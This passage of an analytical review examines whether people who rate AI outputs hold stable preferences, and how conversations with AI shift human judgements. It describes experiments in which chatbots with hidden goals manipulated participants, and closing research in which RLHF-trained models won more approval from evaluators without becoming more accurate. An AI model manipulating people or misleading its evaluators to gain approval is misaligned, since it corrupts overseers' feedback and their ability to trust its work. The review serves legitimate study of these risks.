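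Simonson also thought that the experiments exaggerate how much people construct their preferences. Researchers choose options that are nearly tied, describe them by a few figures and ask for an immediate answer, which maximizes the influence of context. That seems a fair criticism of the typical laboratory task. Bets with expected values of $3.95 and $3.94 are nearly tied, and a method that reverses people's preference between them may be unable to reverse a preference that matters. Bettman, Luce and Payne replied the same year that constructed preferences can be stable. A person who builds her answer in the same way from the same concerns will give the same answer each time.

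Inherent preferences are the closest thing in this literature to a baseline that exists before the question is asked. But the evidence for them is strongest where people can learn from experience what they like, as with a pillow or a kind of music. The clinic's overseer will never learn from experience how many hours of disruption a given risk to patient records was worth, because she will see only how one weekend went, which depends partly on luck.

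### Where construction is strongest

The way a question is asked generally affects people's answers less when they are familiar with the options and the trade-off. Arbitrary numbers had little effect on prices for ordinary goods in the replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, while Isoni and colleagues' lists strongly affected the price people put on a ticket with a small chance of £50, which few people have had to value. The student who priced the same long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points priced the safer bet at 400 every time. Experience does not always prevent inconsistent valuations, however. Loomes and colleagues cite a 2002 study by List in which professional sports card dealers valued a smaller set of cards above a larger one that included it.

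If people can see that one option is better in every respect, the method of asking should not affect their choice. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) with two lotteries, one of which was at least as good as the other for every ball that might be drawn. When the outcomes were lined up for direct comparison, everybody chose the better lottery. When the researchers merged some of the outcomes, which hid the comparison but left the odds and prizes unchanged, 58 per cent chose the worse one. Similarly, an overseer comparing a correct program with a broken one can see which is better if she can run both, but may well miss it if she can only read a confident description of each.

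Preferences are most open to construction when values conflict, and practice or a clearer display may not help in these cases. People who choose between fewer deaths and a lower cost, or between a certain rescue and a gamble on saving everyone, understand the options. They care about both sides but have no settled rate for trading one against the other, so the way the question is asked partly determines the rate they use. Kahneman's respondents had seen both descriptions of the disease programmes and knew that the outcomes were identical, but they still could not say which of their two answers they meant.

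## Studies of the people who rate AI outputs

Rating an AI's answers may be easier than the laboratory tasks. An overseer usually compares two finished texts, and one may be plainly better, whereas experimenters design pairs of bets to be nearly tied. How she is asked could therefore affect her answers less. Researchers have only recently begun to check this, and they took part of their method from political scientists, who had long worried about survey answers from people with no opinion.

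### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave when interviewers asked them the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering at random. Converse suggested that these people had no opinion to report, and political scientists came to call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, explain that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option sharply changes the distribution of survey answers.

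The correlation between people's answers in two interviews cannot, on its own, distinguish people who have no opinion from people who have one and report it badly. Suppose 40 per cent of people hold firm views and the rest answer at random, with both groups' answers equally spread out. The correlation will be about 0.4. It will also be 0.4 if everybody holds a firm view but a vague question adds random variance one and a half times as large as the variance of the views.

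John Zaller offered a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought that people hold competing considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a rater has four thoughts about two AI replies on abortion: reply A is balanced, it is sympathetic, it is clear, and reply B is more direct. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will pick A three times in four. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this as a score difference of 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. But if the instructions mention directness, the fourth thought will come up more often and she may pick B most of the time, so the 75 per cent describes her choices only under the original instructions.

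Whether a rater's answers have a baseline depends on which explanation is right. If she has a view but reports it inconsistently, averaging many answers can recover it. If she constructs her answers when asked, each way of asking may have its own average. If she has no view at all, her average shows only how she tends to use the scale.

### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types: non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference; constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot; measurement artifacts, where the rater misreads the task or misuses the scale; and genuine preferences, which may not be settled. They propose telling these apart by checking how consistent a person's scores are, treating instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of construction. Most datasets don't allow such checks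 because hardly anyone in them rated the same output twice, but two came close enough to make an attempt possible.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 1,500 people from 75 countries talking to 21 language models, often about controversial topics. People scored the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that raters would not anchor on earlier scores. Raters could therefore repeat an earlier score only roughly, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise.

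Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for closely similar items that the same person had rated, using a program that scores the similarity of two texts, with 1 for identical ones. With a threshold of 0.9, they report 683 pairs, and in 136 of these (20 per cent) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. It is hard to know how far to trust this percentage, because in a robustness check they applied the same threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs and found 55 per cent inconsistent. The average difference they report alongside the 20 per cent figure, 23.7 points, fits the 55 per cent figure better. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to bring the overall average to 23.7.

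Some of the 136 differences may also be reasonable. In 71 pairs, the prompt or the reply differed slightly, so the rater could have had a reason to prefer one. In another 21, the text matched but came from different models. In the remaining 44, one person gave the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart, and 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand.

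| Type | Cases out of 44 | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

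The Kanye West example fits Zaller's account well. A rater will score the reply high if she thinks of it as balanced and low if she thinks of it as evasive, and the same person can think of it either way. It is hard to imagine a preference that would produce the scores in the greeting example, but having no preference about a greeting differs from having no opinion on a political question. The rater may have thought the reply was fine each time, and scored it 100 when she meant that nothing was wrong with it and 50 when she meant that it was nothing special. This would explain every score except the 10. If she had compared the greeting with a rude reply, she would probably have chosen the greeting every time.

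The 44 cases may not measure stability over time either. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, the model that had scored highest gave two replies to each message, and the rater scored both. If the two replies were identical, she would have seen them together and scored them within moments of each other. The three scores for "Hello" must have come from more than one screen, but many of the other cases could have come from a single screen. In four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, one score is exactly 50, about the middle of the slider, where a rater might leave a duplicate she saw no point in judging.

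The table also doesn't show how common each type is among ratings in general. A language model that picks its words with some randomness will repeat a greeting exactly far more often than an argument about abortion, so greetings and thanks are probably overrepresented. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent cases, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell how often consistent ratings are non-attitudes. Their sorting also depended on whether they could think of a plausible preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern follows largely from how they sorted the cases, though they present it as support for their categories.

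### Different scores for equivalent requests

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. No request appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave them only seven pairs of requests and 673 observations, each one person's scores for one pair. In 240 observations (36 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

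However, the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful in four of the seven pairs, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. About 106 of the 240 differences came from people who scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. Only one researcher compared the requests in the other three pairs, and judged that they ask for the same thing in different words. These pairs are a fairer test, and 47 of their 281 observations (17 per cent) differed by more than 30 points.

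In two of these pairs, some raters scored the two versions very differently, but the averages were far apart in only one. The first pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, with one version mentioning a security researcher and the other someone studying how to test a system's defences. Although 22 per cent of raters gave the versions scores more than 30 points apart, the averages were 48 and 49, because the individual differences cancelled out, as random errors would. The second pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The version about overriding controls and ignoring alarms averaged 80, while the version about maximising power and suppressing the automatic shutdown averaged 65. One person gave the first version 100 and the second 0.

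The gap between the reactor versions is this study's best evidence that raters constructed their preferences, because adding more raters would not close it. But it comes from a single pair, and a rater who knows little about reactors could mistake maximising power for an ordinary engineering goal. In that case, she misunderstood one request, and her preferences need not have changed.

### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

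Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent raters judged the PluriHarms requests 13 points more harmful on average than less consistent raters did. They infer that unstable judgements bias the data towards leniency. If so, collecting more ratings would not correct the bias, because the errors would not cancel out.

They measured consistency by comparing each person's scores on similar requests, not by asking people twice. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance of the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across all the requests.

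Suppose one rater gives five privacy requests 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, a variance of 14, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. If random picks would also have a variance of 800, the ratios of the raters' variances to the random variance are about 0.02 and 1, and the second rater counts as inconsistent. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of graded severity, so the second rater may have read them more closely. The first may object to anything that touches on privacy, which would make her both "consistent" and strict. Such differences could produce the 13-point gap even if everyone's preferences were stable.

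Removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the majority verdict on about 11 per cent of requests, though the paper reports 18.6 per cent. Both figures come from simulated panels of five raters, which called a request harmful if most members scored it above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the raters differed from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, and those drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11. The published percentage seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent.

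Even those 17 reversals don't show that the original verdicts were wrong. Many of the requests were borderline by design, so any filter that keeps the stricter raters will reverse some verdicts. Isolating the effect of inconsistency would require comparing this filter with another that selects equally strict raters on other grounds. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

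Inattention could explain many of the inconsistent scores more simply. PRISM raters earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and some of them probably stopped concentrating. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency depended on wording and content. Their reply is fairly persuasive for the reactor requests, because inattention alone would not favour one wording, but less so for greetings, which a bored rater is especially likely to score without thinking.

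### Asking the same people again

Deliberately asking people to repeat their comparisons gives cleaner evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They were less consistent when they had called one reply "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences because they considered the slight ones too unreliable.

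Ten people is a small sample, and the result does not distinguish noise from construction, since either would reverse a slight preference more easily than a strong one. Still, it suggests a problem for developers who train a reward model only on which reply people preferred, and not on how strongly. They give a judgement that might have changed by the end of the week the same weight as one that would have lasted.

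Raters can be more consistent when they judge similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which people rated the similarity of two AI replies on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, so this test would have missed many of the differences that Ghafouri and colleagues counted, but the result is still good evidence that the raters were not answering at random.

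Different raters agreed much less with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha for similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each rater may have consistently applied her own standard. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks miss this problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers that reflect a real preference, but perhaps not the one the developers meant to ask about.

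### Defending the reply one rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiments to the rating of AI replies. In those earlier experiments, people defended a face they had not chosen. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each picked the better reply in 20 pairs. After some of the choices, participants saw the chosen reply on a new page and were asked to explain why they had picked it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

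Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In one case, a participant chose a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The participants' reasons suggest that many of them had not entirely lost track of their choice. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5 per cent), the reasons matched the reply the participant had chosen, although the page no longer displayed it. In 42 trials (21 per cent) they matched the swapped reply, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. The exact numbers are uncertain because Wu had language models sort the reasons and then checked the results by hand. Still, participants who described the merits of a reply that was no longer on the screen had evidently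 formed some judgement of it earlier, so it is hard to argue that they had no preference in those 69 trials.

The 91 per cent may also overstate how often people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the page showed the wrong reply. Nine people who never said this described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants may have suspected a fault in the website and not thought it worth mentioning. The replies in each pair were also probably often similar in quality, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

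Ordinary rating systems record the choice when the rater clicks and don't swap answers. In Wu's experiment, the swap took place after participants had chosen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any recorded preferences are wrong, let alone 91 per cent of them. A person who misses a swap may still have had a preference, just as a diner who doesn't notice that the waiter has brought the wrong wine may still have chosen her order deliberately. The result matters more where a system later tells people what they preferred, for example when an assistant summarises an overseer's past decisions and asks her to confirm them.

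Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, since developers often use them in place of people. When Wu calmly told them that they had chosen the other reply, nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time. But the models could still read their earlier answers, including their reasoning. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Some of the models had apparently been checking the claim against their written reasons, which Wu's human participants could not do.

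### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then examined what would happen if some recorded preferences were wrong. He trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels, and tested how often they gave the higher score to the reply that people had preferred. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 20 and 30 per cent reversed, it fell by 2.5 and 4.5 points. The average difference between the two replies' scores shrank much faster, halving at 16 per cent reversed labels for a small model and at 33 per cent for a larger one.

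The Bradley-Terry formula explains how both can be true. Suppose the true difference in score between two replies is 1, so that raters prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the labels are reversed at random, the recorded share is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68 per cent, which implies a difference of 0.78. With 30 per cent reversed, the recorded share is 59 per cent and the difference is 0.37. A still gets the higher score, so the model is correct on an accuracy test even though the difference has shrunk by more than half. With 50 per cent reversed, the difference is zero and the labels contain no information.

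A smaller difference in scores is harmless by itself, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes it easier for errors in the model to reverse the order of two replies. To test the practical effect, Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies and evaluated the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

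Errors in close comparisons were especially damaging. Reversing the 30 per cent of labels where the reward model scored the two answers most similarly nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent where the scores differed most left most of it intact. Close comparisons are also where the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were least consistent. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas an inconsistent rater chooses each answer some of the time, so his experiment is probably harsher than real inconsistency. The experiment also tests only the effect of wrong labels, and there may be no right label if people construct their preferences.

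### Designing the question to suit the model

Developers can influence raters, just as an AI or someone trying to trick them can. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues argue in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026) that developers should influence how raters express their preferences. Reward models depend on an assumption about how people turn what they value into choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit this assumption, whereas researchers usually try to make the assumption fit people better.

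The participants first learned the scoring of a simple driving game, in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared short clips of a vehicle's route. For example, two clips might start 10 moves from the goal. In the first, the vehicle makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up 13 moves from the goal. In the second, it makes three moves straight towards the goal without collecting any coins. Someone who judges by the *partial return*, the points scored within the clip, prefers the first, which scores −1 to the second's −3. But if neither vehicle collects any more coins, the first can finish with at most 36 points and the second with 40. The second clip is therefore preferred by someone who judges by *regret*, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible play.

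The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other. In the first, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. About 40 people took part in each condition, and their choices moved clearly towards whichever standard they saw. In the second, they taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two, and this also worked. But when people moved on to a different game, only the training in partial return had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people.

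The third method changed only the question. A control group of nine read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each clip left the vehicle. This wording significantly moved their choices towards regret, which was not the standard the researchers had intended.

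These results are evidence of construction, because the choices changed while the scoring stayed the same, but they don't suggest that the participants lacked preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. A person can hold both views without contradiction, but when asked "Which do you prefer?" she has to guess whether the researcher means the outcome or the decision. Different ways of asking may therefore sometimes produce different results because people are answering different questions.

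Influence of this kind seems legitimate in the game for reasons that don't depend on the participants' original answers. Unlike an AI trained on ratings, the designers don't benefit from a favourable rating. They want the choices to reflect the scoring more accurately, and because they know the scoring, they can check whether they succeeded. They did this by training an agent on the learned reward model and measuring how well the agent played. Changing the question or the display usually made good play more common, but training people in partial return made the result worse in the original game.

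All of this assumes an underlying reward function, meaning a set of values that stays the same however the question is asked. The assumption is reasonable in the game only because the researchers supplied the values. Nobody had a view on how many points a coin was worth until they read the instructions. Outside the game, a designer who changes the question cannot easily tell whether she has helped people express their values or helped decide what those values are. Suppose the clinic's overseer has to choose between a cheap plan and one that keeps the old database running for a month. Asking her about immediate outcomes may lead her to choose the first, while asking about good decision-making may lead her to choose the second. The designer cannot check either answer because no one has given the overseer point values for damaged records and lost hours.

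## Experiments in which talking to an AI changes people's judgements

Talking to an AI before making a judgement can influence that judgement, just as the wording of a question can. Researchers measure this influence by randomly assigning some people to talk to the AI and others to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can use the control group's answers to estimate what the others would have said without the conversation. The measured effect of the AI also depends on what the experimenter has the control group do instead, which might be reading, writing or chatting about cats. The participants in these experiments judged dilemmas, policies and investments, not AI outputs, so applying the results to overseers takes some extrapolation.

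### Influence without advocacy

In a preregistered experiment, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026, *Deflecting the Value Compass*) tested an AI that had no position to argue for. Their 200 US participants read three real dilemmas and wrote advice to the person facing each. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people it described.

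The groups differed only in what they did before advising on the second dilemma. Fifty people each discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The 50 people in the control group read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated considerations already in the dilemma.

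To measure priorities, the researchers took each person's average rating on seven items about personal interests, such as success and independence, and subtracted their average on ten items about social interests, such as tradition and concern for others. All four groups began at about −0.4, the score of someone who averages 4.2 on the personal items and 4.6 on the social ones. After the conversations, scores had risen more than the control group's, by 0.31 points with Gemini, 0.38 with Claude and 0.43 with ChatGPT (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Participants mainly gave higher ratings to personal success and status, while their ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

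A developer therefore can't rule out influence by forbidding an AI to recommend anything, because the AI still chooses which considerations to raise and how long to dwell on each. Rahman and colleagues suspect that all three systems lean towards the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The conversations also took 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed to the shift. The researchers did not score which side people's advice took, so we don't know whether anybody recommended something different. The shift also isn't feedback tampering as defined earlier, because it didn't make anyone's feedback easier for the AI to satisfy.

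By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the groups no longer differed detectably. The scores of people who had talked to an AI fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, which was less than they had risen, so these people had only partly returned to their earlier priorities. The rest of the gap closed because the control group's scores, which had been rising throughout, rose by another 0.11. Perhaps writing advice and answering questions about values three times raises everybody's scores. The experiment can't show whether the AI-written text contributed to the control group's rise, because every group had some input from an AI when advising on the second dilemma.

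### An AI with a side to take

Earlier experiments used an AI that favoured one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The control group wrote unaided. The others had one of two writing assistants based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text. One assistant favoured social media and the other opposed it. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Each assistant moved opinions towards its own side by about 0.2 standard deviations.

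Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because people who state an opinion may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand. These recollections had shifted by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on which assistant the person had used. The prior baseline is hard to obtain because asking first may change what the person goes on to think, while asking later yields a memory that the AI may already have influenced.

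Using two assistants with opposed slants helps with this problem. Both groups had the same kind of help, so the difference between them shows the effect of the slant, whatever an unaided writer would have thought. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in which the suggestions capture a writer's attention, she accepts them readily because she still feels in control, and she then works them into her own tone and reasoning. The evidence for this mechanism is not strictly causal.

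Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported larger changes that lasted two weeks. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. After rating each of four misdeeds, they spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they spent the time chatting about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5.

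When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The changes during those two weeks were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

The chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless the rating was already 5, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. Someone who usually thinks a misdeed deserves a 6 but happens to give it an 8 will probably give a lower rating next time, whoever she has talked to. In the control condition, high and low ratings were mixed and averaged about 5.5, so such drifts would have largely cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The control condition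 also had people chat about cats, which kept them from thinking about the misdeed. Five minutes of thought might moderate an extreme rating by itself, and this control cannot separate that effect from the effect of the chatbot's arguments.

Teng's participants rated the same misdeeds again and may have remembered their answers, whereas Rahman's answered new questions about their general values after reading a different dilemma. These experiments therefore don't establish that open persuasion lasts for weeks while a thinking partner's influence fades within the hour.

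### Manipulation compared with one-sided cards

In the largest of these experiments, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that, unlike rational persuasion, deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

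Participants gave their view on a public policy, said how they would split money between two investment funds, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. Most then talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a set direction. Under explicit steering, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information. The control group turned over information cards, which also favoured one side. The experiment therefore compares the AI with another way of arguing for the same conclusion, rather than with no persuasion.

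The researchers counted how many people switched sides and how many strengthened their existing view by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They reported the results as odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 people switched after talking to the explicitly steered AI and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean that the AI and the cards worked equally well. The table gives the share of people who changed, with the odds ratio in brackets.

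| Subject | Change | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Investment | Switched sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Supplements | Switched sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Policy | Strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Investment | Strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
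| Supplements | Strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |

The explicitly steered AI also affected people's decisions about money in the investment task, where 62 per cent risked a bonus on their chosen strategy after talking to it, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. In the policy task, the AI's effect on donations was not statistically significant.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But the explicitly steered AI strengthened the views of 59 per cent of people in the supplement task and only 49 per cent in the investment task, though the tasks used different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The AI's odds ratio is far lower for supplements because the cards it was compared with strengthened 58 per cent of views there and only 17 per cent in the investment task.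 The supplement cards carried reviews from supposed users, while the investment cards carried analysts' opinions. The researchers acknowledge that unusually persuasive health cards may explain part of the difference. With less persuasive cards, the same conversations about supplements would have produced a much higher odds ratio.

### Whether tactics predict effects

How often an AI uses manipulative tactics may be a poor guide to how much it influences people. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight such tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the AI's replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, but the shares of people who switched sides, 49 and 46 per cent respectively, did not differ significantly. Explicit steering did have a larger effect on some measures in the other two tasks, where the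 researchers did not count tactics.

People whose AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move in its direction, while those whose AI disparaged another group, or cast doubt on people and institutions around them, were more likely to. These are only correlations. An AI may well appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make such appeals look ineffective. The counts are also imprecise, since the language model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set with many difficult ones.

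*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports a similar result with 1,035 people who asked a chatbot everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some chatbots had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and others had none. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

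Asking the participants doesn't seem to help much either. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only 30 per cent of people noticed a slant even when the assistant contradicted their own view. Teng's participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about cats, and how highly Rahman's participants rated the AI did not predict how far their priorities shifted. Comparing participants with other people may therefore be the only way to tell that the AI had an effect, so it matters more who those other people are and what they did.

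### Changing what the control group does

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with an AI for about ten minutes. The control group instead recorded their own views, which gave them a chance to think about the subject without an AI. An AI instructed to hold that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinions towards that view, and one instructed to hold the opposite moved them the other way, but by less. A third AI, with no instructed position, also moved opinions in the pro-feminist direction.

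Many people would regard that third AI as neutral, and Frantzi and colleagues could have used it as the control. If they had, the pro-feminist AI would have seemed less persuasive and the opposing AI more persuasive, even though the participants' answers would have been the same.

Ordinary conversation with an AI does not always have a measurable effect on opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that opinions changed by only 0.12 points more, on a five-point scale, among people who talked to a chatbot than among a control group who read fixed statements. That difference was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 0.17, so the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly half a point. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), cited by Rahman and colleagues, held the content constant and found that an interactive writing assistant shifted attitudes more than the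 same suggestions shown as fixed text. Interaction can apparently influence attitudes beyond the effect of the content, though how much probably depends on the task.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel so that the researchers could tell whether the AI changed people's views. To judge whether the changes were good, the researchers compared them with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Opinions on the 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

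The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI conversations did not bring them closer at all. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that AI may move people in the same direction as the polls by quite different means. They acknowledge that their standard is normative, and argue that people who disagree about a policy could still agree that deliberation is a legitimate way to change one's mind about it. That seems reasonable, but opinions after a deliberative poll are no more free of outside influence than opinions after a chat with an AI, since somebody selected the reading material and the experts.

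### What a difference between groups can establish

A well-run experiment of this kind can show that two ways of forming a judgement cause people to reach different judgements on average. As with any no-AI baseline, this holds whether or not anyone had a preference beforehand.

However, we can learn little about any one person from an average. Suppose talking to an AI raises the ratings of half the people in a group by 2 points and lowers those of the other half by 2. The group's average will match the control group's, although the AI has influenced everyone in it. A single overseer can't be in both groups, and if she rates before and after the conversation, her first rating may affect her second.

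The experiment also cannot show which group's judgement was uncorrupted. Talking to ChatGPT moved people 0.43 points towards personal focus compared with reading a fixed text, but it would be equally accurate to say that reading the text moved people 0.43 points towards social focus. Calling either group's priorities corrupted requires a further reason, such as that the AI lied, hid its purpose or exploited a weakness. The Google DeepMind researchers can point to such reasons because they wrote the hidden goals themselves. In Rahman's experiment, the AI had no hidden goal and no side to promote, so anyone who thinks it corrupted people's priorities would have to argue that reading a summary is a better way to form them.

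## Models trained on approval, in experiments and in use

In the experiments on conversation, researchers decided what the AI would argue for. A model trained on people's approval can learn to influence its raters without anyone intending it to. To tell whether higher ratings come from influence or from better work, we need to check them against something else. Some studies use an answer key, while others use outside judges, a company's written rules or what users say later.

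### Where the right answer is known

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with answer keys to test whether RLHF makes a model better or only more convincing. In one task, the model was given a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

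For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

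The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose.

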